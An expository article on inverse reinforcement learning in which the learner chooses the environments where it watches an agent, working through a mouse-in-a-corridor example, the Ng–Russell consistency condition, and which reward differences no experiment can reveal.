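# Learning a reward function by choosing which environments to observe an agent in

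## What is being inferred, and what does choosing the environment add?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and what it wants is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses "inverse reinforcement learning" for both the problem and the class of methods that try to solve it.

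Behaviour in a single setting usually fits many reward functions. A small body of work tries to narrow them down by letting the learner (whoever infers the reward) choose the settings in which to watch the agent. To their knowledge, Amin and Singh (2016) were the first to pose this version of the problem, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### A mouse in a corridor

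A mouse is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The squares are the *states*. At each step the mouse has three *actions*: move left, move right, or stay. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of ending up in each state after taking a given action in a given state. On a dry floor they are all 0 or 1, so a move right from square 2 always ends in square 3, and a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. On a slippery floor the same move might work nine times in ten. Together, these probabilities are the corridor's *dynamics*. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step the mouse has to wait. With $\gamma = 0.8$, a food pellet one step later is worth 0.8 of a pellet now.

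Amin and Singh define an *environment* as a set of states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor. They leave out the reward because it belongs to the agent and the learner does not know it. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

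Now give the mouse a *reward* $R(s)$ each time it arrives in state $s$, counting a step spent staying put as an arrival. Say square 4 pays 1 and the other squares pay nothing. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. An *optimal policy* is one whose value is the highest possible from every state at once. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares inverse reinforcement learning with its older cousin in economics, give the equation, due to Richard Bellman, that the best attainable values must satisfy. For rewards paid on arrival it reads

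$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,\bigl[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

where $P_a(s,s')$ is the chance that action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. The value of a state is the reward for the next arrival plus the discounted value of the place reached, under the best available action.

In the corridor, staying in square 4 earns $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$. Square 3 is also worth 5, since one step to the right puts the mouse in square 4. Square 2 is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, and square 1 is worth 3.2. The optimal policy is to walk right and stay at the end.

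### Running the problem backwards

Suppose the learner knows the corridor and sees this policy in full, but must infer the reward. Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the main difficulty is degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

In the corridor, if the rewards for squares 1, 2 and 4 stay the same, the mouse behaves identically for any square 3 reward between −4 and 1. Above 1, it stops at square 3. Below −4, reaching square 4 is no longer worth crossing square 3. If the reward is between −4 and 1, the learner can't tell whether the mouse detests square 3 or likes it almost as much as its destination, even after seeing its choice in every square. With a wall between squares 3 and 4, the behaviour of a mouse to the left of the wall would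 reveal more about the reward for square 3.

| Reward for square 3 | Optimal behaviour, open corridor | Optimal behaviour in squares 1 to 3, wall between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | walk right, stay in 4 | keep out of 3 |
| 0 | walk right, stay in 4 | anything at all |
| 0.5 | walk right, stay in 4 | walk to 3 and stay |

Amin and Singh make the same point with a two-dimensional maze. Their agent takes the shortest path to a square labelled x from wherever it starts. One explanation is that x carries a large reward and every other square carries none. Another is that a square y is also rewarding, though less so than x, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in this maze. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's behaviour in the new maze shows that y is rewarding.

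Another maze gives a rough lower limit on the value of y relative to x. In it, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.8, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, that the agent stays where it arrives, and that nothing else in the maze matters to it. Choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 then means that y is worth at least $0.8^7$ times as much as x, or about 21 percent. Any starting square from which the agent still heads for x would give an upper limit in the same way.

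Much of the earlier literature took another route out of the difficulty. It accepted the one environment and added a preference among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell, for instance, suggest picking a reward that sets the observed policy as far apart as possible from its inferior rivals. That yields an answer, and such answers have been useful in practice, but in the corridor it amounts to a guess about the mouse's feelings towards square 3 with no observation behind it. Moving the wall replaces the guess with evidence. (Some ambiguity survives any number of walls, such as the units in which reward is measured.)

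### Why not just copy the behaviour?

If the task and environment never change, a learner that has seen one complete demonstration can keep repeating it without knowing the reward, as Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) concede in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Knowing the reward starts to matter when the environment changes. A machine that copied the mouse's open-corridor policy would, once the wall was up, push against it in square 3 indefinitely. That is optimal if square 3 is worth 0.5, but if it is worth −2, the machine receives −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −10, when it could have moved back to square 2 and received 0. A machine that knew the reward would work out the optimal policy for the new layout.

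Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour gave little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate choices under other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of how Danes behaved under the old tax could not have produced this forecast, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how accurate the estimated preferences are.

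Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. Ng and Russell give two uses for their method, which are finding out what a natural system is optimising and acquiring skills from a demonstrator. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who studies what motivates a mouse. Amin and colleagues are also concerned about safety. A programmer can easily write a reward for parallel parking, but a car that pursues it may block in other parked cars. The courtesies that a good driver shows on every trip are much harder to write down, so the learner has to infer them from what the driver does, and inferring them wrongly can cause harm on the next task.

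An inferred reward does not always do better than copying, however. A learner that had watched only the open corridor, and had settled on 0.5 for square 3 when the truth was −2, would plan a route into square 3 and lose just as much as the machine that copied. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a noisy agent, which favours better actions but does not always take them, and then tested it in 1,000 environments that were not used in training. Their score is the value lost in the worst of the 1,000, multiplied by 100. When the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, a reward inferred from just one of them scored 18.18, and copying scored 15.05. Collecting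 the 100 demonstrations from all ten environments in turn lowered the inferred reward's score to 3.15.

So a learned reward can work in new environments where a copied policy fails, but only if the learner has identified the parts of the reward that matter there. In these tests, observing the agent in one environment was not enough to identify them.

### The protocol

The papers differ in detail but share one procedure:

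1. The learner picks an environment from its *universe*, the set of environments it is able to set up.
2. The agent acts in that environment while the learner watches.
3. The learner revises its estimate of the reward, using everything it has seen so far.
4. If any of the *budget* is left, the learner goes back to step 1.

An *experiment* is one environment and the behaviour observed in it, and the budget is the number of experiments the learner may run. The learner can observe different amounts of behaviour in step 2. Amin and Singh distinguish policy observation, where the learner sees the agent's action in every state, from trajectory observation, where it sees only the actions in states the agent visits. Trajectory observation is more realistic but gives the learner less information. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024),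 the learner watches one trajectory per round; Villin and colleagues allow a batch of trajectories.

The procedure assumes that the agent's reward stays the same across environments, that the learner knows each environment's dynamics or at least has a simulator of it, and that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, wherever the learner puts it. The last assumption is hard for a mouse to meet, because it spends its first runs in an unfamiliar maze finding out where the walls are. Its routes on those runs are therefore weak evidence of its preferences.

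### Limits on the universe and the budget

A learner with complete control over the dynamics could present the agent with any choice, but real experimenters have far less control. Amin and Singh give the example of a grid maze in which the experimenter can build walls anywhere but cannot make a single step take the agent from a bottom corner to a top one. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics laboratory, which can change the mass, friction or starting position of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator, which can change the state of the road. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention moving objects and adding obstacles or, for driving, using a different car, place or time of day. These changes are easy to make, but they cover only a small part of the possible dynamics, so the learner cannot discover aspects of the reward that would affect the agent's behaviour only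 under other dynamics.

Observations are hard to collect in large numbers, because each robot demonstration takes a skilled operator's time and an animal or a volunteer will do only so many runs. A learner that depends on a human demonstrator typically has a handful of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore doubt that methods from ordinary reinforcement learning will carry over. Designers there often train a program on thousands of randomly varied environments, which is practical because only the program has to act.

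If rebuilding the environment takes longer than collecting a demonstration, as it may for a physical maze, it makes sense to collect several demonstrations before each rebuild. The batches in Villin and colleagues' set-up allow this.

### A new environment or more of the same

Choosing a new environment can tell the learner things about the reward that more data from the same environment cannot. More data from one environment brings the learner closer to knowing the agent's policy there, which helps when the agent is noisy or the learner has seen only a few paths through a large maze. Before Amin and Singh, work on active inverse reinforcement learning mostly sought this knowledge by letting the learner ask what the agent would do in a particular state of one fixed environment. The learner can learn at most the full policy from such questions. In the corridor, it had the full policy from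 the start, and the reward for square 3 could still be anywhere from −4 to 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a maze to illustrate the limit of watching an agent in only one environment. The maze contains three goal squares and some patches of lava, and the agent walks to the nearest goal while avoiding the lava. Someone who watched it in the same maze, however many times, would see it reach the same goal and learn nothing about the other two. Over three rounds in three different mazes, their learner located all three goals and most of the lava. Villin and colleagues state more generally that, for noisy agents, some changes to the reward don't affect behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there will reveal them.

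Not every new environment helps. Suppose the learner had put the wall in the open corridor between squares 1 and 2 instead of between 3 and 4. The mouse in square 2 would still walk right, the reward for square 3 could still lie anywhere from −4 to 1, and the learner would have used up one of its experiments.

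## Which reward functions fit a series of observations?

The limits of −4 and 1 on the reward for square 3 came from comparing a few routes by hand. In a maze with a hundred squares, the learner needs a method that does not depend on spotting the right routes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a list of linear inequalities that a reward function satisfies exactly when it makes a given policy optimal. The learner can compute these inequalities from the environment and the policy.

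### Deriving the Ng–Russell condition

The states are numbered 1 to $d$, and the column vector $R$ lists their rewards. For each action $a$, $P_a$ is the $d \times d$ matrix whose row $s$ gives the probabilities of moving to each state after taking $a$ in state $s$. For a policy $\pi$, row $s$ of the matrix $P_\pi$ is row $s$ of $P_a$, where $a$ is the action that $\pi$ assigns to $s$.

Let $W(s)$ be what an arrival in $s$ is worth to an agent that follows $\pi$, meaning the reward for that arrival plus the discounted rewards for all later ones. The next arrival comes one step later, in a place that $P_\pi$ determines, so

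$$W = R + \gamma P_\pi W, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad W = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1. It equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which means that its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to be in $s'$, counting from an arrival in $s$. For the mouse that walks right and stays in square 4, with $\gamma = 0.8$,

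$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 & 2.56 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 & 3.2 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row describes a mouse that has just arrived in square 1. It passes through squares 2 and 3 once each, then stays in square 4 from the third step on. The steps in square 4 together count for $0.512 + 0.4096 + \dots = 2.56$.

Now suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. Its expected total is row $s$ of $P_a W$, whereas following $\pi$ from the start gives row $s$ of $P_\pi W$.

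A policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure pays. If a departure does pay in some state, then a policy that always makes it there beats $\pi$, so $\pi$ was not optimal. If none pays, then $P_\pi W$, which is the value $V$ of the policy, equals the largest of the $P_a W$ in every state. Since $W = R + \gamma V$, this is the Bellman equation again, and the optimal values are its only solution, so $\pi$ is optimal. Writing out $W$ gives the Ng–Russell condition:

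$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality for each row, that is, for each state. It is easiest to read from the right. $R$ is the candidate reward. The inverse turns it into the worth of arriving in each state. The difference $P_\pi - P_a$ then compares the places where the agent's own action leads with the places where $a$ would have led.

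Ng and Russell give the reward for being in a state rather than for arriving in the next one, but the condition is the same. Oh proves their version in a few lines in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for the current state does not depend on the agent's next action, so it cancels when one compares actions, leaving only the expected value of the next state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition in its original form, for an agent that takes the same action in every state. That form is as general as the one above because the learner can relabel the actions in each state.

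### What one experiment leaves over

For the open corridor, most of the inequalities repeat or follow from others. Three are left:

$$R(3) \le R(4), \qquad R(2) \le 0.2\,R(3) + 0.8\,R(4), \qquad R(1) \le 0.2\,R(2) + 0.16\,R(3) + 0.64\,R(4).$$

The right side of each inequality is a weighted average of the rewards ahead of the mouse, with weights that add up to 1. The mouse walks on only if this average is at least as high as the reward of the square where it could otherwise stay. If squares 1 and 2 have reward 0 and square 4 has reward 1, the first inequality means that the reward of square 3 is at most 1, and each of the other two means that it is at least −4. A learner that knows none of the four rewards has to find them all, and the same inequalities relate them to one another.

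A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per state. Amin and Singh assume that every reward lies between a known minimum and a known maximum, which confines the point to a box. Each inequality then cuts the box with a plane through the origin (a hyperplane, if there are more than three states) and discards one side. They write $K(E,\pi)$ for the *consistent set* that remains after observing policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, which contains all rewards under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls this the "feasible set", as does much of the recent theory, and Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the "behavioral equivalence class".

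Linear inequalities alone define the consistent set, so it is a *convex polytope*, which has flat faces and contains the straight line between any two of its points. If two reward functions both explain the behaviour, every weighted average of them does too, because a policy that earns at least as much as every rival under both rewards also does so under their weighted average. The all-zero reward satisfies every inequality as an equality, so no behaviour can exclude it if the box contains it.

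The set includes its faces, where the agent is indifferent between the action it takes and another. If square 3 is worth exactly 1, a mouse in square 3 does equally well by staying or walking on, so walking on is still optimal. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if the inequality is strict for every action the agent does not take, the observed policy is the only optimal one.

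The polytope is easy to compute with. A maze of 10 by 10 squares with five actions gives at most 400 inequalities in 100 unknowns. The learner can check one candidate by computing $W$ and comparing a few hundred pairs of numbers. It can find the highest reward that a particular square could have by using linear programming, the standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear inequalities.

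If the learner can describe each square by a few features, such as its colour, the only unknowns are one weight per feature. Brown and Niekum write the same condition in terms of these weights. For each feature, they compare the discounted number of times the agent will meet it after the action it chose with the number after another action. The weighted sum of these differences must favour the chosen action. The sets of weights that satisfy this condition are again intersections of half-spaces.

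Giving the rewards more freedom has the opposite effect. Some papers let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, so that the four-square corridor has twelve unknowns. For such rewards, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to construct every one that fits in a task of fixed length. The method assigns any value to each state, works out which rewards for the agent's own actions would produce those values, and then sets the rewards for all other actions so that they are equally good or worse by any amount. It can produce a reward of 0 for whatever the agent did and −1 for anything else, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, give as an example of a reward that always fits. A machine that pursued this reward in a new environment would repeat the old actions even if walls blocked them, so the reward is the copied policy in another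 form. Making the reward depend only on the square the agent arrives at rules out most such constructions, because two actions that lead to the same square must then have the same reward.

### Several experiments

The agent has the same reward in every environment, so a reward that explains the whole series must lie in every one of the polytopes. For a series of experiments $\mathcal{E}$, Amin and Singh define

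$$K(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{(E,\pi)\,\in\,\mathcal{E}} K(E,\pi).$$

The intersection of convex polytopes is a convex polytope, and the learner obtains this intersection by adding the new inequalities to the old list. Twenty-five mazes of 100 squares give up to 10,000 inequalities but still only 100 unknowns.

Suppose the learner knows the other three rewards of the mouse whose reward for square 3 is 0.5. Observing the mouse in the open corridor narrows the reward for square 3 to between −4 and 1. Observing it in the corridor with a wall between squares 3 and 4 shows only that this reward is at least 0. Together, the observations narrow it to between 0 and 1. Only the open corridor can give the upper limit, because a mouse that can't reach square 4 can't show that it prefers square 4 to square 3.

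An extra experiment can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new behaviour would be suboptimal under some reward that was still possible. Geometrically, this means that at least one of the new planes cuts off part of the polytope. The wall between squares 1 and 2 did not narrow the range for square 3 because none of its planes cut off any of the polytope.

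*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) intersects sets in the same way for several demonstrators in one environment. Each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum by up to a stated amount, which moves the planes outwards but leaves them flat. The paper proves that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and it gives a condition that guarantees the set shrinks. Suppose the demonstrators so far have visited 40 combinations of state and action between them, and a new one spends 20 percent of its discounted time on other combinations. The set is then certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's stated shortfall is below $0.2/40 = 0.005$. This limit is less strict than it looks, because the paper scales the rewards to add up to 1 over all combinations, so a typical reward is small too. The set may still shrink if the shortfall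 is larger, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

If the intersection is empty, one of the assumptions must be false. The agent may have made a mistake or wanted different things in different mazes. A single mistake by a noisy agent can exclude the true reward, so Villin and colleagues replace the intersection with a confidence ellipsoid that is likely to contain the true reward.

### When the learner sees only a path

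The Ng–Russell condition requires all of $P_\pi$, but observed trajectories may not reveal all of it. Amin and Singh therefore count a reward function as consistent if at least one way of filling in the unseen actions makes the completed policy optimal. Each way of filling them in gives a polytope of reward functions, and the consistent set is the union of these polytopes.

A union of convex sets may not be convex. Suppose that a mouse stands before two one-way doors. The left door leads to a junction, from which the mouse can go to square x or square y. The right door leads to a square that the learner knows has a reward of 0.5. All three squares are equally far from the start, the mouse stays in whichever one it reaches, and there are no other rewards. The mouse goes through the left door, and the learner can't see where it goes next.

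If the mouse went on to x, then the reward at x is at least 0.5 and at least as large as the reward at y. If it went on to y, then the reward at y is at least 0.5 and at least as large as the reward at x. So the learner knows only that the reward is 0.5 or more in *at least one* of the two squares. If each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, the reward functions that fit, plotted with x and y as the axes, fill a unit square except for its lower left quarter. They include the one with 0.8 for x and 0 for y, and the reverse, but not the average of the two, 0.4 for each, because a mouse with that reward function would have taken the right door. A learner that averaged the reward functions that fit could therefore end up with a reward function that doesn't fit.

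The number of pieces can also be enormous. If a path covers 12 squares of a 100-square maze with five actions, there are $5^{88}$ ways to complete the policy, or about $3 \times 10^{61}$. Most of them aren't optimal under any interesting reward, but identifying which ones requires a further argument.

Lazzati and colleagues supply such an argument for one important case, deterministic agents in tasks of fixed length. They require the agent's behaviour to be optimal only from its starting state, whereas earlier definitions required it to be optimal in every state, including those the agent never enters. The agent's choices in states it never reaches therefore don't affect whether a reward fits. If the learner has seen what the agent does in every state it reaches, a reward fits exactly when no other policy would earn more from the same start. Each alternative policy contributes one linear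 inequality, so the set of rewards that fit is convex again. Kim and colleagues avoid listing these policies one by one by introducing an unknown value for each state and expressing the same requirement as a short set of linear conditions on the rewards and these values.

Dents therefore appear only if the agent reaches, or might reach, a state where the learner doesn't see what it does. This happens when the recording stops early, as in the example with the two doors. It also happens when the agent's movements are partly random, because one run on a slippery floor shows only one of the places the agent could have slid to. If the learner had watched the mouse walk on from the junction to x, only one of the two pieces would have remained.

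Lazzati and colleagues call the agent's behaviour in unreached states irrelevant. This is true for their purpose, because a machine trained on any of the fitting rewards, in the same environment and from the same start, will never enter those states either. In a new environment it may well enter them, and then it matters whether the observations showed only the agent's path or its full policy.

How much a path reveals depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, where the agent heads for the upper left corner. The full policy shows that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough that avoiding it is worth a detour. One path shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white. A path from the top right corner, where avoiding the grey cell takes a detour, reveals as much as the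 full policy.

### Two squares at the ends of two arms

A smaller example lets us draw and measure the consistent set. From a start square, two separate arms lead to squares x and y, whose rewards (also written $x$ and $y$) lie between 0 and 1. The mouse stays at whichever of these squares it reaches. The learner knows that all other squares have reward 0 and that $\gamma = 0.8$. It can set the lengths of the arms, but it sees only which arm the mouse chooses at the start.

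Let y be $m$ steps away and x be $k$ steps further. Going to y earns $0.8^{m-1} \times 5y$ in total, and going to x earns $0.8^{m+k-1} \times 5x$. Dividing out the common factors, the mouse goes to y exactly when

$$y \ge 0.8^k x,$$

with either choice possible if the two sides are equal. The length $m$ has dropped out, so an experiment amounts to a choice of $k$, and each $k$ tests whether the ratio of $y$ to $x$ is above or below one particular number.

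The possible rewards form a square with sides of length 1. The experiment divides this square along a line from (0, 0) with slope $t = 0.8^k$. The rewards above the line remain possible if the mouse goes to y, and those below it remain possible if the mouse goes to x. For $t$ up to 1, the part with $y \le tx$ is a triangle with base 1 and height $t$, so its area is $t/2$. The last column of the table shows what a mouse with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$ would do.

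| Extra steps to x, $k$ | Ratio tested, $0.8^k$ | Area where $y \le 0.8^k x$ | Choice if $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | x |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | x |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | x |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.256 | x |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.2048 | y |
| 5 | 0.3277 | 0.1638 | y |

After several experiments, the consistent set is a wedge with its point at (0, 0). It lies between the highest line that the mouse's choices show the reward function to be above and the lowest line that they show it to be below. For this mouse, experiments with $k = 2$ and $k = 5$ leave the ratio between 0.3277 and 0.64, and the wedge has an area of about 0.156. A further trial with $k = 1$ would not shrink the wedge, because a mouse that prefers x when it is two steps further away must also prefer it when it is one step further away.

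The wedge is convex even though the learner never sees what the mouse does after the start. This is because only the square at the end of each arm gives a reward, so the learner only needs to consider the continuation in which the mouse walks there and stays.

### The same two squares in one corridor

Now put x and y at the two ends of a single corridor of eleven squares, and let the learner see the whole policy. A mouse standing $i$ squares from y is $10 - i$ squares from x, so x is $k = 10 - 2i$ steps further away than y. Each of the nine squares in between therefore poses one of the two-arm choices, with $k$ running through 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8. (A negative $k$ means that y is the more distant one, which tests ratios above 1.)

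The mouse walks to $y$ from nearby squares and to $x$ from squares beyond some point. If $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, it still walks to $y$ from three squares away, where $k = 4$, but it walks to $x$ from four squares away, where $k = 2$. This switching point alone shows that the ratio $y/x$ lies between 0.4096 and 0.64, which leaves a wedge with an area of 0.1152. In the two-arm maze, the learner would have had to pick the right two experiments to learn this. Repeating the observation in a corridor of twelve squares, where $k$ takes odd values, narrows the range to between 0.4096 and 0.512 and the area to 0.0512.

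A single path through the eleven-square corridor narrows down the possible rewards much less than the full policy does. If the mouse starts three squares from y and walks there, the learner finds out that $y$ is at least $0.4096x$. The rest of the walk adds nothing, because a mouse that prefers y from three squares away also prefers it from two squares away and from one. That leaves an area of 0.7952, about seven times as much as the full policy leaves in the same corridor.

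## What is the most that any series of experiments could reveal?

Longer corridors would give tighter bounds on the ratio of y to x. But the learner could infer this ratio only because it knew that the other squares had reward 0. Without that knowledge, it could not distinguish a mouse with rewards of 1 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 elsewhere from a mouse with rewards of 2 for x, 1.5 for y and 1 elsewhere. The two mice would behave identically in every maze, even though the ratio is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

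At best, a series of experiments can reveal which class of *behaviourally equivalent* reward functions the agent's reward belongs to. Amin and Singh call two reward functions over the same states behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever its actions, dynamics and discount factor. Brown and Niekum's similar term covers only a single environment. Ambiguity between equivalent rewards is *representational unidentifiability*, which no experiment can remove. Ambiguity between non-equivalent rewards that fit everything observed so far is *experimental unidentifiability*, which a different environment might remove.

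### Units and the zero point

Multiply every reward by a positive number $\alpha$ and add the same number $c$ to each. The result, $\alpha R + c$, is equivalent to $R$. To see why, take any environment and any policy $\pi$. The extra $c$ comes with every arrival, so it adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to the worth $W$ of arriving in each state. With $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of ones, the new worth is

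$$W' = \alpha W + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{1}.$$

The Ng–Russell condition requires $(P_\pi - P_a)W'$ to be at least 0 in every row. Each row of $P_\pi$ and of $P_a$ adds up to 1, so $(P_\pi - P_a)\mathbf{1} = 0$ and the constant drops out:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)W' = \alpha\,(P_\pi - P_a)W.$$

Since $\alpha$ is positive, each inequality holds for the new reward exactly when it holds for the old one. The same policies are therefore optimal under both rewards in every environment.

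The constant cancels out only if the mouse keeps collecting it forever, wherever the mouse goes. If a maze has an exit after which all rewards stop, adding 1 to the reward on every square inside gives the mouse a reason to delay leaving. A learner that knows the reward beyond the exit is 0 can measure the other rewards from that zero, as the learner in the two-arm maze could.

To compare reward functions regardless of units, Amin and Singh subtract the lowest reward from every reward and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The result is the function's *canonical form*. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and every constant reward function becomes 0 everywhere. Two reward functions with the same canonical form are equivalent, by the argument above, and if their canonical forms differ, some environment will distinguish them.

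Suppose first that the two rewards agree on a best and a worst square but put square 3 at 0.4 and 0.6. They can be told apart in an environment with two actions that work the same way from every square. One action leads to square 3, and the other is a gamble that leads to the best or the worst square with equal chances. The present choice has no effect on later options, so the mouse only compares the expected rewards of the next arrival. At 0.4 it always gambles, and at 0.6 it never does. If the rewards disagree about which square is worst, a choice between two squares at every step is enough. Suppose square 1 is worst under the first reward, while under the second, square 2 is worst and square 1 is better. A mouse with the second reward must always choose square 1, while a mouse with the first does at least as well by choosing square 2, so the sets of optimal policies differ. The same method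 works when the rewards disagree about the best square.

The remaining freedom also appears in economics, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out. In that theory, a person's preferences among lotteries determine a utility function except for its units and zero point.

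### Why a constant reward always fits

The all-zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment, and so does every other constant reward within the permitted range. These rewards therefore stay in the consistent set however many experiments the learner runs, so no behaviour can prove that the mouse cares about anything.

Amin and Singh allow for this in their definition of success. An algorithm *identifies* the reward if its output is equivalent to the agent's reward whenever that reward is not constant. If the reward is constant, any output counts as success. The approximate version allows an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry of the canonical form.

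The exemption is unavoidable because an indifferent mouse may do anything, including walk right in every corridor, as a mouse that wants square 4 would. An algorithm that receives the same observations from both mice has to give the same answer for both. If it always recognised indifference, it would misjudge the mouse that wants square 4.

Assumptions about how the agent breaks ties can change this. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action with some positive probability. An indifferent mouse would then try every action in every square, and a full description of its policy would reveal its indifference. They concede that this assumption may be strong, but they think its failure would do little harm if the learner only needs to find a good policy. A learner that wrongly treats some unused actions as inferior will still not mistake a bad action for a good one.

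The units of reward, too, are unidentifiable only because the agent never errs. Suppose that the mouse is noisy and that the learner knows the exact formula for its choice probabilities. Doubling all the rewards then makes serious mistakes rarer, which the learner can detect if it sees enough choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents of this type, changing the scale of the rewards changes behaviour. But the learner must know the formula's *temperature*, the number that sets how random the choices are, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the mouse's behaviour unchanged.

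### Liking to be somewhere or liking to get there

So far the mouse's reward has depended only on the square it arrives in. If it may also depend on where the mouse comes from and which action it takes, much more remains hidden. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and change the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. Along a path through $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the additions come to

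$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The sum doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so this is true in every environment with the same discount factor.

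In the mouse's corridor, with $\gamma = 0.8$, let $\Phi$ be 5 at square 4 and 0 at every other square. The table gives the rewards before and after.

| Move | Likes being in square 4 | Likes getting there |
|---|---|---|
| into square 4 from elsewhere | 1 | 5 |
| stay in square 4 | 1 | 0 |
| out of square 4 | 0 | −5 |
| any other | 0 | 0 |

One mouse enjoys every moment in square 4, while another enjoys arriving, feels nothing while it stays, and hates leaving. Walking from square 2 to square 4 and staying there is worth 4 to both mice. A psychologist could not learn which of these ways a mouse feels about square 4, however many times they rebuilt the maze.

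Changing the discount factor would distinguish the two mice. Each mouse could start one step from square 4 and one step from another square that gives a reward of 1.5 for every step spent there. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the other square is worth 7.5 and square 4 is worth 5, so both mice choose the other square. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the other square is worth 3. Square 4 is now worth 2 to the mouse that likes being there but still 5 to the mouse that likes getting there, so only the second mouse chooses it. Amin and Singh's definition of an environment includes the discount factor, so in theory the learner may vary it, but it is hard to see how anyone could set a mouse's discount factor in a laboratory.

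Potential shaping was developed for a different problem: the bonuses that programmers often add to a reward to speed up learning can backfire. Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the bonus had been based on a potential, the program would have lost by riding away from the goal what it gained by riding towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form never change the optimal policies. They also proved that any other bonus may change them, unless the programmer knows more about the environment.

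If rewards depend only on the square the mouse arrives at, potential shaping can only shift their zero point. A potential that varied between squares would make the reward depend on where the mouse came from, so if every move is possible, the potential must be the same number $k$ everywhere. Shaping then adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward. In a maze of 100 squares, there are 2 numbers that a learner with state-only rewards can never determine, the scale and the shift. If rewards may depend on the whole move, there are 101, the scale and one potential per square.

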